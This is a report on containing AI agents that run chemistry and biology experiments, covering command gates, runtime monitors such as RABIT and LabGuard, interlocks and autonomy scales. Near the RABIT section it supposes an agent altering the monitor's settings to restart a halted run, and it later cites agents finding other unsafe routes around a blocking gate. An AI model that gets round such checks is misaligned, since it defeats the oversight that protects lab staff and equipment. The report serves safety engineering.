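# Containing AI systems that run their own chemistry and biology experiments

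## AI-run laboratories and what containment must hold

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, solar-cell films, enzymes and drug candidates. In some, the software is an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, including laboratory equipment. Runs can last days or months. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review from the research organisation MITRE, lists a mobile robot that performed 688 experiments in eight days and a cell-culture robot that tested 143 growing conditions over 111 days.

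Containment means everything that keeps an AI system's actions, and what its experiments produce, within set limits. An older use of the word in AI safety refers to the proposal to seal a highly capable AI off from almost all contact with the outside world. A laboratory agent cannot work under that kind of isolation, because its job is to move real liquids around. The limits have to be placed elsewhere, and the options depend on how the laboratory works.

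### One experiment from start to finish

Coscientist, an agent that chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built around OpenAI's GPT-4, is a convenient example. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes step by step how it works and includes a low-risk task with coloured liquids. Three wells of a 96-well plate (a plastic tray of tiny cups) held red, yellow and blue solutions, and Coscientist had to find out which colour was in which well.

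A copy of GPT-4 called the Planner reads a goal written in plain text and can respond with four commands. GOOGLE searches the web, DOCUMENTATION searches equipment manuals, PYTHON runs calculations, and EXPERIMENT sends code to laboratory hardware or writes a procedure for a person to follow. For the colour task, the researchers switched off internet access and added a command that passes the plate to an instrument that measures how strongly each sample absorbs different wavelengths of light.

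The Planner first prepared small samples of the original solutions by writing a program for a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes between wells with a pipette. After the robot ran the program, the Planner requested a measurement and received the name of a file containing a spectrum for every well. It then wrote more code to find the wavelength at which each well absorbed most, and used the results to work out the colours. Its answer was correct, but it needed a hint from the researchers to think about how different colours absorb light.

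A real research campaign repeats this cycle many times. In a harder test, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to maximise the yield of a chemical reaction within 20 rounds. In each round, it chose the conditions, received the yield and explained its next choice. The yields came from tables of earlier experiments, so no reaction took place, but a live laboratory follows the same procedure. The paper *ChemOS*, which presents software for coordinating such laboratories, calls this the closed-loop approach and contrasts it with combinatorial chemistry, where chemists design the whole campaign before the first experiment starts. The difference matters for safety because most experiments in a closed loop have not been chosen when the campaign begins, so nobody can review the full list beforehand.

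### Automation, cloud laboratories and the levels of autonomy

A liquid handler that repeats a fixed program all night is automated but not autonomous. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a self-driving laboratory differs from earlier high-throughput and cloud laboratories mainly because it selects its experiments, adapts its methods and joins several tools into one workflow.

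A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers, or their AI systems, use remotely. Tobias and Wahab use the term strictly, for a service that executes the detailed commands its subscribers submit as code. Technicians still do the jobs that are too awkward to automate. Either a person or an AI agent may write the code, so a laboratory can be both cloud and self-driving. In SAMPLE, a 2024 project, a university group's agent chose enzyme variants, and robots at the company Strateos made and tested them. Coscientist wrote code for another company, Emerald Cloud Lab, which ran a caffeine sample through one of its instruments. OpenAI's GPT-5 has since designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

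The data from the caffeine run showed a small flaw. An air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automated quality control for cloud laboratories. Tobias and Wahab make the broader point that a knowledgeable person is less likely to notice a mishap at a remote site in time to stop it. However, Boiko and colleagues, who built Coscientist, considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than a machine that somebody has simply connected to the internet, because the big operators screen customers' requests.

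Laboratories vary in how much of the work people still do, and researchers describe this with a scale taken from cars. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* proposed the same levels for laboratories, with the investigator as the "driver". There are now several versions of the laboratory scale. The table compares the one in Tobias and Wahab with a newer one from Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*.

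| Level | Fox and Martens | Tobias and Wahab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People perform every step | (the scale begins at 1) |
| 1 | Single instruments run automatically; people decide the sequence | Machines help with defined tasks |
| 2 | Linked instruments run a fixed pipeline; people schedule and interpret | Software takes over some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol |
| 3 | People direct the experiments remotely, through code | The system completes at least one cycle of the scientific method alone; people handle anomalies |
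| 4 | The system proposes and runs successive experiments; people oversee goals and safety | The system also revises its hypotheses as results come in |
| 5 | The system also forms hypotheses and interprets results, with minimal human involvement | People set only high-level research goals |

The most important disagreement between the two scales is at Level 3. On one scale, a person plans every experiment at that level, while on the other the machine can run whole cycles by itself. A safety officer therefore learns very little from "Level 3" without knowing which scale is meant. Tobias and Wahab knew of no laboratory at the highest level, Level 5, in July 2025, and by September 2026 Fox and Martens saw such capabilities only in narrow domains.

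Tobias and Wahab describe a second scheme that scores hardware and software autonomy separately, which is probably more useful for containment. When Coscientist planned and ran real coupling reactions, people carried the plates by hand but made none of the decisions, so software autonomy was high and hardware autonomy was moderate. The manual step was an accidental safeguard, because a person carrying a plate can notice that something is wrong with it. Having a robot move the plates would remove that safeguard even if the AI did not change.

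### What a sandbox leaves uncovered

Coscientist's PYTHON command ran its code inside a Docker container, a common tool for isolating a program from the rest of a computer. Boiko and colleagues did this to protect the user's machine from anything unexpected the Planner might request. The container is a sandbox, which is an isolated environment, simulated or physical, where actions can run without affecting anything outside it. The EXPERIMENT command, however, ran code on the laboratory hardware, as the system was built to do.

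Now suppose that the agent misplaces a decimal point while calculating volumes for the colour task and gets ten times too much blue. The calculation runs normally in the container. No file outside the container changes and no program gets out. The liquid handler then pipettes the volume it was given, and blue liquid floods the neighbouring wells, ruining the plate even though the sandbox worked as intended.

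Containment must hold three separate things: the agent as software, including the files, networks and passwords it can reach; the commands it sends to equipment; and the substance or living organism the experiment produces. Each can go wrong while the other two are in order. The flooded plate is a failure of commands alone. A flask can also break and spill its contents after a series of sensible commands.

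The worrying errors are those that software does not catch by itself, such as dispensing the wrong volume or the wrong liquid, because the program usually keeps running. An error such as a wrong function name stops the program. Coscientist made this kind of error when it used the wrong name for a heater function while preparing its coupling reactions, and it then consulted the manual and corrected the program.

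The basic tool for controlling commands is a command gate, which is software between the agent and the equipment that passes, changes or refuses each request. A gate with the capacity of each well on file would have refused the blue liquid. It would still approve a normal dose for a well that somebody had already half filled if its records listed that well as empty. One remedy is to let the gate try a command first in a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory that sensor data keeps up to date. But Canty and colleagues, who discuss digital twins mostly as stand-ins for slow measurements, warn that such a model gradually diverges from reality.

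An interlock is a device or circuit that makes a dangerous action impossible whatever command the software sends, like the switch that keeps a laboratory centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open. It does not depend on records or simulations, but it covers only the particular danger its designer thought of.

Organisms need their own barriers. Biologists work under one of four biosafety levels, which set physical and procedural protections ranging from ordinary good practice at the bench (level 1) to sealed suites for the most dangerous agents (level 4). Tobias and Wahab explain that biology is harder to contain than chemistry because organisms can copy themselves. Self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most chemical accidents, but a small release of an organism may grow.

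All of these barriers matter more when no people are in the room. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, points out that traditional laboratory safety assumes a trained person is present, such as a chemist who recognises a reaction that is about to overheat or a biologist who spots contamination. Robots do not automatically fill that role, and a robot can drop a vial and keep working. According to *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile laboratory robots, these robots' laser and force sensors do not detect small chemical hazards in their path, such as a stray vial, a contaminated glove or a spill.

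### The case for putting safeguards first

Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. Tobias and Wahab trace them back to the 1980s, and a system called Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes and made discoveries that were reported in 2009. Each of these systems did specialized work, which limited the harm it could do. An agent like Coscientist accepts any request that a person can type, and it can learn to operate an unfamiliar instrument from the manual. Because of this risk, its developers withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States had regulations for AI in science.

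Within months, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned this unease into a general argument in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*. Language models state plausible falsehoods and are poor at foreseeing the risks of long plans, and in a laboratory such mistakes have physical effects. The same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so somebody has to assess what the agent does as well as whether its text looks acceptable. The safeguards of the time mostly screened requests, and the benchmarks mostly measured whether a model refused malicious ones. Tang and colleagues concluded that researchers should put risk control ahead of further autonomy.

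Tang, Jin and colleagues propose measures aimed at people (training, licences and audits of usage logs), at the agent (better alignment with human intentions and more awareness of risk) and at the agent's interactions with its surroundings. Their most concrete suggestion, which belongs to the last group, is to give the agent a fixed, finite list of permitted actions, much as a coding agent might be allowed to read files but not write them. The version published in *Nature Communications*, *Risks of AI scientists* (2025), adds graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts on well-understood, low-risk tasks and gets more freedom as it meets safety targets. They concede that thorough checks slow a system down.

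Tang and colleagues support their argument with a literature survey and did not test attacks on any existing system. Their criticisms of factual errors and weak planning concern older models, which newer ones have far surpassed. Their point about context is less dated, because even an agent that plans flawlessly can do damage if it is wrong about what is in a flask.

Tobias and Wahab are more relaxed. They call supervising self-driving laboratories "essentially a minor extension of traditional laboratory safety" and think these laboratories could make research safer, because people get tired and stop paying attention. But they too want knowledgeable humans to review and approve all experimental plans and code, and they want the system built so that nothing can alter the plans or code after approval.

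The mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, an average of one about every 17 minutes, day and night, and no one is going to review each experiment carefully at that speed. A person can sensibly approve a range of ingredients and quantities once, at the start, and let the software choose experiments within it. That may well be the right approach, but the person has then approved the range rather than the individual experiments, and something other than the person has to keep the software within that range.

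### Self-driving cars and the missing accident reports

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article that later appeared in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, extends the comparison with cars already present in the levels of autonomy. It compares the development of these laboratories with that of other autonomous technologies and urges researchers to prioritize safety as the machines take on a wider range of chemistry. It covers accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures.

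The comparison with self-driving cars fits well in some respects. Tobias and Wahab note that the two big worries about those cars, a mistake in an unexpected situation and a hacker taking control, both have close counterparts in the laboratory. The comparison fits less well for the hazards the machine will face. Roads are messy but change little from day to day, while a laboratory exists to make things that nobody has made before, so its hazards can change with every experiment.

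The biggest difference is that self-driving laboratories appear to have no equivalent of the incident reporting that exists for automated vehicles. When Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) assembled a dataset of automated vehicle incidents in *AVOID*, they could draw on collision reports that California had released since 2014 and on a federal order on crash reporting.

The nearest substitute is the accident record for workplace robots in general, which is also thin. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a search for the word "robot" in the US workplace-safety agency's list of industrial accidents since 1984. The search found 43 cases, all involving injuries and 29 of them fatal, which suggests that the list includes the worst accidents but misses most others. The same paper cites a Finnish study of industrial robots in which only about 20% of accidents happened during undisturbed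 automated runs, while many happened during troubleshooting. If self-driving laboratories follow the same pattern, which they may not, the main risk comes when someone goes in to fix a fault. Fox and Martens report that automated platforms still cope badly with clogs, precipitates and contamination, so people will have to go in fairly often.

Beyond that, research papers mention occasional mishaps, such as the air bubble in the caffeine sample. Tobias and Wahab observe that the literature on self-driving laboratories has not focused on safety, and that scientific papers in general rarely discuss laboratory safety. The lack of reported disasters is therefore weak evidence that the laboratories are safe, especially since a robot that fails to detect a dropped vial won't log it. For now, the main way to find out whether a safeguard works is to stage the accident it guards against.

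## RABIT: checking every robot command at a chemistry laboratory in Vancouver

The Hein Lab, a chemistry group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, has a bench where one robot arm serves five machines: a device that doses powder into vials, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a hotplate and a thermoshaker, which heats and shakes samples. Students run it with short Python scripts. The dosing device's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer left out the line that opens it.

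*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that catches such mistakes before the arm moves. RABIT is both a command gate and a runtime monitor, which is a program that checks the laboratory's state and the next action while an experiment runs. Its developers were worried about inexperienced programmers, and it uses no language model. But because RABIT examines commands, it works the same way whether a student or an AI wrote the script.

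The laboratory already had two kinds of protection. A hotplate's built-in software can reject a temperature above a set limit, but limits built into one machine cannot prevent accidents between machines, such as a robot arm hitting another machine's door. The researchers had also written checks into their scripts, such as one that rejected doses above 10 milligrams. Those checks can cover anything the programmer thinks of, but they were scattered through the code and easy to leave out.

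### One command, step by step

To collect rules for RABIT, the team first searched three months of recorded commands from the laboratory for regular patterns. Some looked universal, such as a door opening before an arm goes in, and others looked specific to this laboratory, such as powder going into a vial before liquid. The team then asked the laboratory's researchers what they wanted to avoid and read their scripts for existing checks. Where the recorded patterns conflicted with what the researchers said, the team followed the researchers. The team did all of this by hand, whereas the later system LabGuard translates rules from written text.

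RABIT describes the laboratory with a set of variables, such as whether a door is open and whether the gripper is holding something. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which must be true once it ends. For example, the gripper must be empty before the robot picks up a vial and holding something afterward.

When an experiment begins, RABIT queries every device and stores the replies as the current state. From then on, a tracing program intercepts each command between the script and the equipment. Suppose the next command moves the arm into the dosing device, which has the precondition that the device's door is open. If the student forgot to open it, the stored state shows a closed door, RABIT raises an alert, and the script halts with the arm still outside.

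If the door is open, RABIT then checks for obstacles. When a simulator is connected, it tests the arm's whole route for collisions with other machines, the walls and the bench. Otherwise, it checks only that the destination is unoccupied, so it can miss an obstacle on the way.

If the path is clear too, RABIT computes the expected state, in which the arm is inside the device, and lets the command through. It then queries the devices again. If the actual state differs from the expected one, RABIT treats this as a machine malfunction and stops the experiment. If they match, the actual state becomes the new current state and the cycle repeats.

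Only the checks made before a command runs can prevent an accident. The comparison made afterwards detects a fault that has already happened, such as a door that jammed halfway, and keeps the next command from making it worse.

The checks add about 0.03 seconds to each command, or 1.5%, without the simulator. Using the simulator raises the delay to about 2 seconds, which more than doubles the time a command takes. Wattoo and colleagues traced most of this delay to the simulator's graphical display and planned to bypass it in normal use.

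RABIT has eleven general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab, one of which requires a stopper on any container that goes into the centrifuge. The rules cover doors, positions, fill levels and limits on settings such as temperature. RABIT could therefore catch an error like the tenfold overdose of blue dye described earlier, and it did stop a researcher who tried to put more powder into a vial than the vial could hold. The rules distinguish solids from liquids but don't mention any particular chemical, so RABIT would not catch someone adding the wrong powder if the amount was right.

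### A simulator, a cardboard laboratory and the real one

To test whether RABIT stops an arm from hitting a centrifuge, someone has to order the arm to hit it. If RABIT has a bug, the test may wreck an expensive machine. The team therefore tested RABIT in three stages, using the first two as a sandbox.

The first stage is a simulator that came with the robot arm. It modelled the arm accurately but nothing else, so the team added the surrounding machines as simple boxes. Tests run quickly and cannot break anything, but the boxes are crude (a real centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere) and the simulator has only one arm.

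The second stage is a physical testbed with two inexpensive educational arms, ViperX and Ned2, and cardboard or toy stand-ins for the other machines. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from Systopia, the university research group that built the testbed, describes three routines. In the simplest, ViperX carries a vial from a rack to the dosing device, then to the thermoshaker, and back to the rack. The second adds a trip to the hotplate with Ned2, and in the third both arms move at once in separate areas. Vials can physically fall and arms can collide on the testbed at little cost. But its arms are less precise than the laboratory's own, which introduces errors that the real bench might not have.

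The third stage is the real laboratory, where results are most accurate, testing is slowest and mistakes do the most damage. Wattoo and colleagues rate the testbed as medium on speed, precision, accuracy and risk, but it exposed several problems that the simulator could not have shown.

### Sixteen bugs

The team first broke every rule on purpose, in the simulator or on the testbed, and RABIT caught every violation. This mainly tested whether they had programmed the rules correctly.

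In the more informative trial, a collaborator played a naive programmer who could edit the testbed's scripts but not touch the equipment. The collaborator made 16 changes that could cause harm, such as deleting a command or entering a wrong coordinate. RABIT caught 8 of them. It caught 12 after the team modified it, and 13 (81%) with the simulator running alongside. It never raised a false alarm, which matters because people who get frequent false alarms start to ignore all alarms.

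The table sorts the bugs by the damage they could do. It lists 12 caught bugs in total, so the results are for RABIT after the modifications but without the simulator.

| Possible damage | Bugs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to walls, the arm's platform or cheap objects nearby | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT caught all six bugs in the most severe class, but the scale ranks severity by cost and does not include injuries. RABIT also does not account for people standing near the robot arm.

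One of the misses was a crash between the two arms, after the collaborator sent Ned2 close to where ViperX already was. To predict the crash, RABIT would have needed both positions in one coordinate system, but the team's conversion was off by 3 centimetres on average. Instead, the team either puts one arm to sleep while the other moves or divides the bench between them with a virtual wall. This is common practice in self-driving laboratories, but it limits how closely two arms can work together.

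Another bug removed the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without one. RABIT has a rule that the arm must be holding an object before it can put one down, but the gripper had no pressure sensor and there was no camera, so RABIT could not detect whether the gripper was empty. More expensive arms can have the same problem. *PREVENT* lists missing objects and misplaced vials among the failures that laboratory robots may not detect.

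A third miss came from a small change to a height setting, which sent the arm too low. RABIT caught the error when the gripper was empty, but a vial held in the gripper stuck out below it and hit the platform before RABIT raised any alarm. The team fixed this by treating a held object as part of the arm.

The extra problem the simulator caught was a command to move the ViperX arm to an impossible position. The arm skipped the move without reporting an error. This can be dangerous if the programmer included the position to steer the arm around an obstacle, because the arm then goes straight to the next position and may hit the obstacle.

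The first score, 8 out of 16, is probably the best guide to how well RABIT would catch new mistakes, because the team made the later changes after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed. Even that score included help from the devices' own limits and the checks in the scripts, which stayed on throughout. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading any of these rates as the chance of catching a bug in everyday use, which would take far more bugs and more laboratories to estimate.

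RABIT also depends on an accurate description of the laboratory. In a small user study, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the equipment details, and the team spent about four more hours correcting them. One error was a minus sign instead of a plus sign in a location, the kind of mistake RABIT is supposed to catch. Once the set-up worked, RABIT stopped every unsafe action the researcher tried. The researcher recommended it for training new graduates and for changing workflows, but wanted it to be more adaptable before using it on complex systems.

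The team also visited the university's Berlinguette Lab, which had stopped using safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions. Most of its machines fit RABIT's categories, though some had awkward shapes or did several things at once.

### When stopping is the dangerous part

RABIT responds to every violation by stopping the experiment, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be dangerous too, because somebody may bump into the arm while it is holding a volatile substance. They suggest that such cases may need a fail-safe procedure instead, but RABIT does not include one.

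The problem goes beyond the arm, because halting a script does not halt a chemical reaction. A hotplate may also stay on because the line that would have turned it off never runs. Depending on the step, the safest response may be to cool a flask, put a stopper in a vial, or finish adding an ingredient that keeps the mixture stable. Somebody would have to work out a safe way to stop at each stage of each experiment, which is a lot more work than writing a single rule to halt the script.

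Emergency-stop buttons have limits too. In *Emergency stops*, the equipment maker Agilent warns that the arm of one of its plate-handling robots may keep moving under its own momentum after someone presses the button. Operators may also be unable to resume the run, so Agilent tells them not to use the button as a pause. It recommends a main button that stops the robot and every other device on the same safety circuit. Stopping everything is clearly right when someone's hand is in the way, but it could be wrong if a reaction needs one of those devices to keep it cool.

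*Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) describes a gentler approach, used in a physics experiment that runs unattended for long periods. Timers detect any routine that takes longer than expected. If a routine keeps failing after the software has adjusted its settings, the whole experiment goes into a controlled shutdown. Backup power keeps the pumps and the messaging system running during a power cut. Chemists could copy the timers and backup power fairly easily, but the shutdown would be harder because a chemistry bench may need a different one for every experiment.

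A laboratory also needs a rule for restarting after a fault. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory run by AI agents where a human must intervene when the same fault occurs twice in a row. The software identifies a fault by its type and the device or setting it came from. It ignores the wording of the error message because that includes volumes and times that change on every run. It also saves the count permanently, so restarting the server does not erase it and let the robot resume.

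Someone then has to clear up. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person deal with faults by using a 3D mouse to steer a UR3e arm, the same model as the Hein Lab's. If troubleshooting is as risky in these laboratories as the Finnish study found it to be around industrial robots, keeping people's hands out of the machine could prevent more injuries than a better alarm would.

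### When an AI writes the script

Two of RABIT's developers, Ivory Zhang and Jason Hein, also worked on using AI to write scripts. *AI-Driven Workflow Planning for Robotic Arms in Self-Driving Labs*, a conference poster by Hao, Zhang and Hein, describes a system that combines a language model with a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions in which each step satisfies the preconditions of the next. Chemists describe a procedure in ordinary language, and the system produces Python code for the arm and the other equipment.

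Hao and colleagues' planner applies preconditions while the script is being written, whereas RABIT applies them while the script runs. If the rules are right, the planner won't produce a plan that sends the arm through a closed door. It cannot predict that a vial will fall over halfway through, so a laboratory would still want a monitor. Hao and colleagues reported reliable results for simple liquid transfers, but found that writing the rules for each machine could be tedious. They justified the planner partly by saying that language models cannot reason. That is no longer a fair description, but even a model that reasons well can benefit from an independent check on the order of steps.

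The Hein Lab's next big software release was *IvoryOS* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a web interface that lets people run a self-driving laboratory without writing code. An optional feature uses a language model to turn a written description into a workflow. The software checks that the workflow uses functions the equipment has, but Zhang and colleagues say that it adds no safety checking of its own. Developers must offer users only safe tasks and guard against unsafe combinations of them. The second job is harder, and RABIT was built to do it. For example, closing a door and moving a robot arm are each safe alone, but together they could result in the door closing on the arm.

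IvoryOS takes 10 to 30 minutes to install for the first time, and it was running on six self-driving laboratories when the paper came out. Setting up RABIT took about seven hours with help from its developers, so a busy laboratory would likely install IvoryOS first.

A later add-on lets AI applications such as Claude Desktop operate equipment through IvoryOS. The IvoryOS documentation recommends giving the AI standing permission only for tasks that handle information, and separately approving each task that moves equipment. However, one of the equipment tasks starts a whole campaign in which an optimiser picks the conditions, so a single approval can cover many experiments. The add-on also offers several ways to stop, including a pause and an option to finish the current round before cancelling the rest, so that no sample is abandoned halfway.

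AI-written code for laboratory equipment is spreading beyond Vancouver. University of Cambridge's *AI-Powered Code Compresses Microscope Software Development from Months to Weeks* describes a team that used ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to write a microscope's control software in three weeks, and warns that small errors in such code could cause collisions. *Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* reports that scripts from an AI system called LabscriptAI passed simulation 89.1% of the time. This is a good result, but RABIT's trial showed that a simulator can omit equipment, such as a second robot arm.

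The trial does not show how well RABIT would handle an agent, because the collaborator made small edits and could change only the scripts. An agent with wider access to the laboratory computer might, without meaning any harm, also change RABIT's settings to get a halted experiment running again. The laboratory in *La Agente Óptima* keeps some of these controls out of the agent's reach. A technician has to set up the robot at its own computer before a campaign can start, and the software will not run a robot that has no vials.

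## LabGuard: turning written safety rules into automatic checks

RABIT's developers wrote its rules by hand after interviewing the Hein Lab's chemists. That is manageable for fifteen rules, but most laboratories' manuals, operating procedures and hazard statements contain far more safety knowledge than that. People wrote these documents for readers who know which actions count as mixing, which beaker the writer meant and how serious a mistake would be. A robot's control software has none of this background knowledge.

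*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically translates written safety rules into software checks. A language model reads each rule once, before the experiment, and ordinary software does all the checking after that.

### From a sentence to a blocked pour

The paper gives the example of a written rule for hydrochloric acid, which some descaling products contain: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in household bleach. LabGuard's translator turns the rule into a record with six fields.

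| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the kind of check |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Links the rule to real containers |
| Condition | The destination must not already hold an incompatible substance | Defines the test |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the test runs |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
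| Response | Block | Determines what happens after a violation |

A compiler then verifies that the record is complete, that its substances are in the laboratory's registry, and that LabGuard's library has a ready-made check for this type of rule. It rejects records that fail. For the rest, it fills in the matching check with the substances and any numbers to produce a runtime monitor.

Suppose the robot is about to pour the acid into a beaker of bleach. LabGuard intercepts the proposed action and activates every monitor that covers pouring. The monitors compare the action with the current state of the laboratory, including each container's contents, fill level and temperature. One of them finds the two substances in its table of incompatible pairs and blocks the pour. If the beaker held water, the pour would go ahead and LabGuard would update its record of the contents before the next action.

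LabGuard can also modify an action. If a movement is too fast, for example, LabGuard caps each of the arm's joints at 80% of maximum speed and lets the movement continue.

Because no language model takes part while the robot is working, the same action in the same state always gets the same verdict, and an agent cannot use persuasion to pass the check. But a mistranslated rule stays wrong until somebody notices.

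### Training and testing the translator

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the public chemical database PubChem, 50 written by experts specifically for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing expanded the set to 812 examples. Five annotators with backgrounds in chemistry or robotics reviewed the examples, which cover 15 types of rule, from incompatible chemicals (132 examples) to limits on force (20).

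Some of these rules don't suit a robot well. Many of the PubChem statements concern protective clothing, ventilation or exposure, and LabGuard turns these mainly into limits on movement, heat checks and checks on the order of steps. A slower arm may well spill less, but a chemist who read the same warning would put on gloves or switch on a fume hood.

The translator is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model that the team trained on the examples. They also restricted its output to valid records and added a pattern-matching program that helps identify substances. To see how it handled unfamiliar writing, they trained it on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each source had been the test. They then ran the resulting monitors in a simulated laboratory called LabUtopia and counted the runs in which something unsafe happened.

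| Translator | Conditions translated exactly | False interventions | Runs with an unsafe event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training on the rules | 11.4% | 11.3% | 39.5% |
| Pattern matching, no language model | 15.8% | 8.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (a larger model), no training on the rules | 16.3% | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the rules | 19.6% | 7.5% | 28.7% |
| Full LabGuard system | 23.1% | 6.2% | 23.8% |

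The main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. This compares two translators, with monitors running in both cases. It doesn't measure the benefit of adding LabGuard to an unprotected laboratory, because the comparison has no figure for a laboratory without monitors.

The untrained translator is also a weak baseline, since simple pattern matching did better. The full system beat pattern matching by about 10 percentage points, and each system's results varied by 6 to 9 points (one standard deviation) between sources. The advantage is probably real, but nearly a quarter of the simulated runs still had an unsafe event.

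The monitors helped even though only 23.1% of conditions were exactly right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the translator being much better at identifying which actions a rule covers, where it scored 79.4 out of 100. Once the right check runs at the right moment, the library and the registry supply much of the missing detail. This makes sense for incompatible chemicals, where the check needs little more than two names. It is less reassuring for a temperature limit, because a check with the wrong number can run at the right moment and still let the flask overheat.

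### Seventy staged hazards

The team also wrote 100 short scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, and replayed them through the monitors. The monitors caught 34 of the unsafe scenarios with pattern matching, 41 with the trained translator, and 54 when the annotators' correct records replaced the translator's output.

Bad translation accounts for the difference between 41 and 54, and a stronger language model could probably close much of that gap. Better translation cannot help with the other 16 scenarios, which got past every version because LabGuard has no monitor of the right type, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions.

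With the trained translator, LabGuard also raised false alarms in 7 of the 30 safe scenarios, and it raised 4 even with the correct records. Both rates are well above the 6.2% in the simulated runs, and a laboratory might be tempted to stop using LabGuard, as the Berlinguette Lab stopped using its safety sensors.

Another test used a deliberately difficult pouring task and a controller that was bad at it. Without LabGuard, the robot completed 10% of its attempts and averaged 2.8 safety violations per attempt. With the full system, it completed 40% and averaged 0.6 violations. When each part of LabGuard was tested separately, the most effective was the filter that limits the arm's movements. It cut violations to 0.9 per attempt, while neither the planning module nor the chemistry checks got them below 1.5. The filter's limits are fixed numbers in the software and don't come from any translated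 rule. In this task, at least, much of the benefit came from a component that any laboratory could install without a language model.

On ordinary tasks such as stirring and heating, LabGuard intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not lower the success rate. However, LabGuard itself logged the violations in these runs, so the count would not include any hazard outside its rules.

Yang and colleagues state plainly that their simulations do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where labels and sensors may be wrong.

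### Rules that block the wrong thing

Businesses that use AI agents for customer service face the same translation problem. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn an airline's and a retailer's written policies into rules for a command gate. Structural defects would have kept 36.7% of the airline's rules and 13.2% of the retailer's from working. One policy required the agent to verify a customer's identity before doing anything else, but the translated rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the login tools. A laboratory rule that requires closing the door first could likewise block the command that closes it.

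Yu and colleagues found these defects with ordinary software that compares each rule with the list of available tools. They also replayed the rules over records of past conversations, which exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly. Laboratories could do the same with little effort by running new rules against the logs of old experiments that went well. With the repaired rules, the share of the airline agent's consequential actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Automatic translation can evidently work well when the software has a complete list of possible actions and can look up every fact it needs, but in a chemistry laboratory it often can't look up every fact.

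*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a wider review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), identifies translation as the main bottleneck in this kind of work. On one benchmark, language models got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain, and newer models may do considerably better.

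The review also describes how agents can get around checks, which better translation would not prevent. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The controller in LabGuard's simulations learned its movements by imitating demonstrations and does not look for ways around a blocked action. Language-model agents often do, so testing LabGuard with one would be more demanding.

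### LabEvolver's three-part gate

In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in charge of a real robot arm with a camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. The agent prepares solutions with a chosen acidity by pouring, measuring and pouring again. It picks from 11 types of action and decides details such as the amount as it goes.

Every action must pass three tests before the arm moves. First, the command must be well formed, so a pour with no target beaker would fail. Second, the action must fit the current stage of the procedure, so the agent cannot pick up the pH meter while the arm is holding a test tube. Third, the action must be physically feasible given the latest measurements. If an action fails any test, the arm stays still and the agent receives a note identifying the problem, which it uses to make a new plan.

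LabEvolver also keeps a memory of earlier trials, including what worked and why the gate blocked certain actions. One entry might record that a solution with a starting pH of 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. Wang and colleagues asked three language models to bring a solution to pH 5, with and without this memory. With the memory, the average number of blocked actions per run fell from 6 to 0.67. Most of the drop came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which went from 15 blocked actions to 2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2 to 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 1 to 0.

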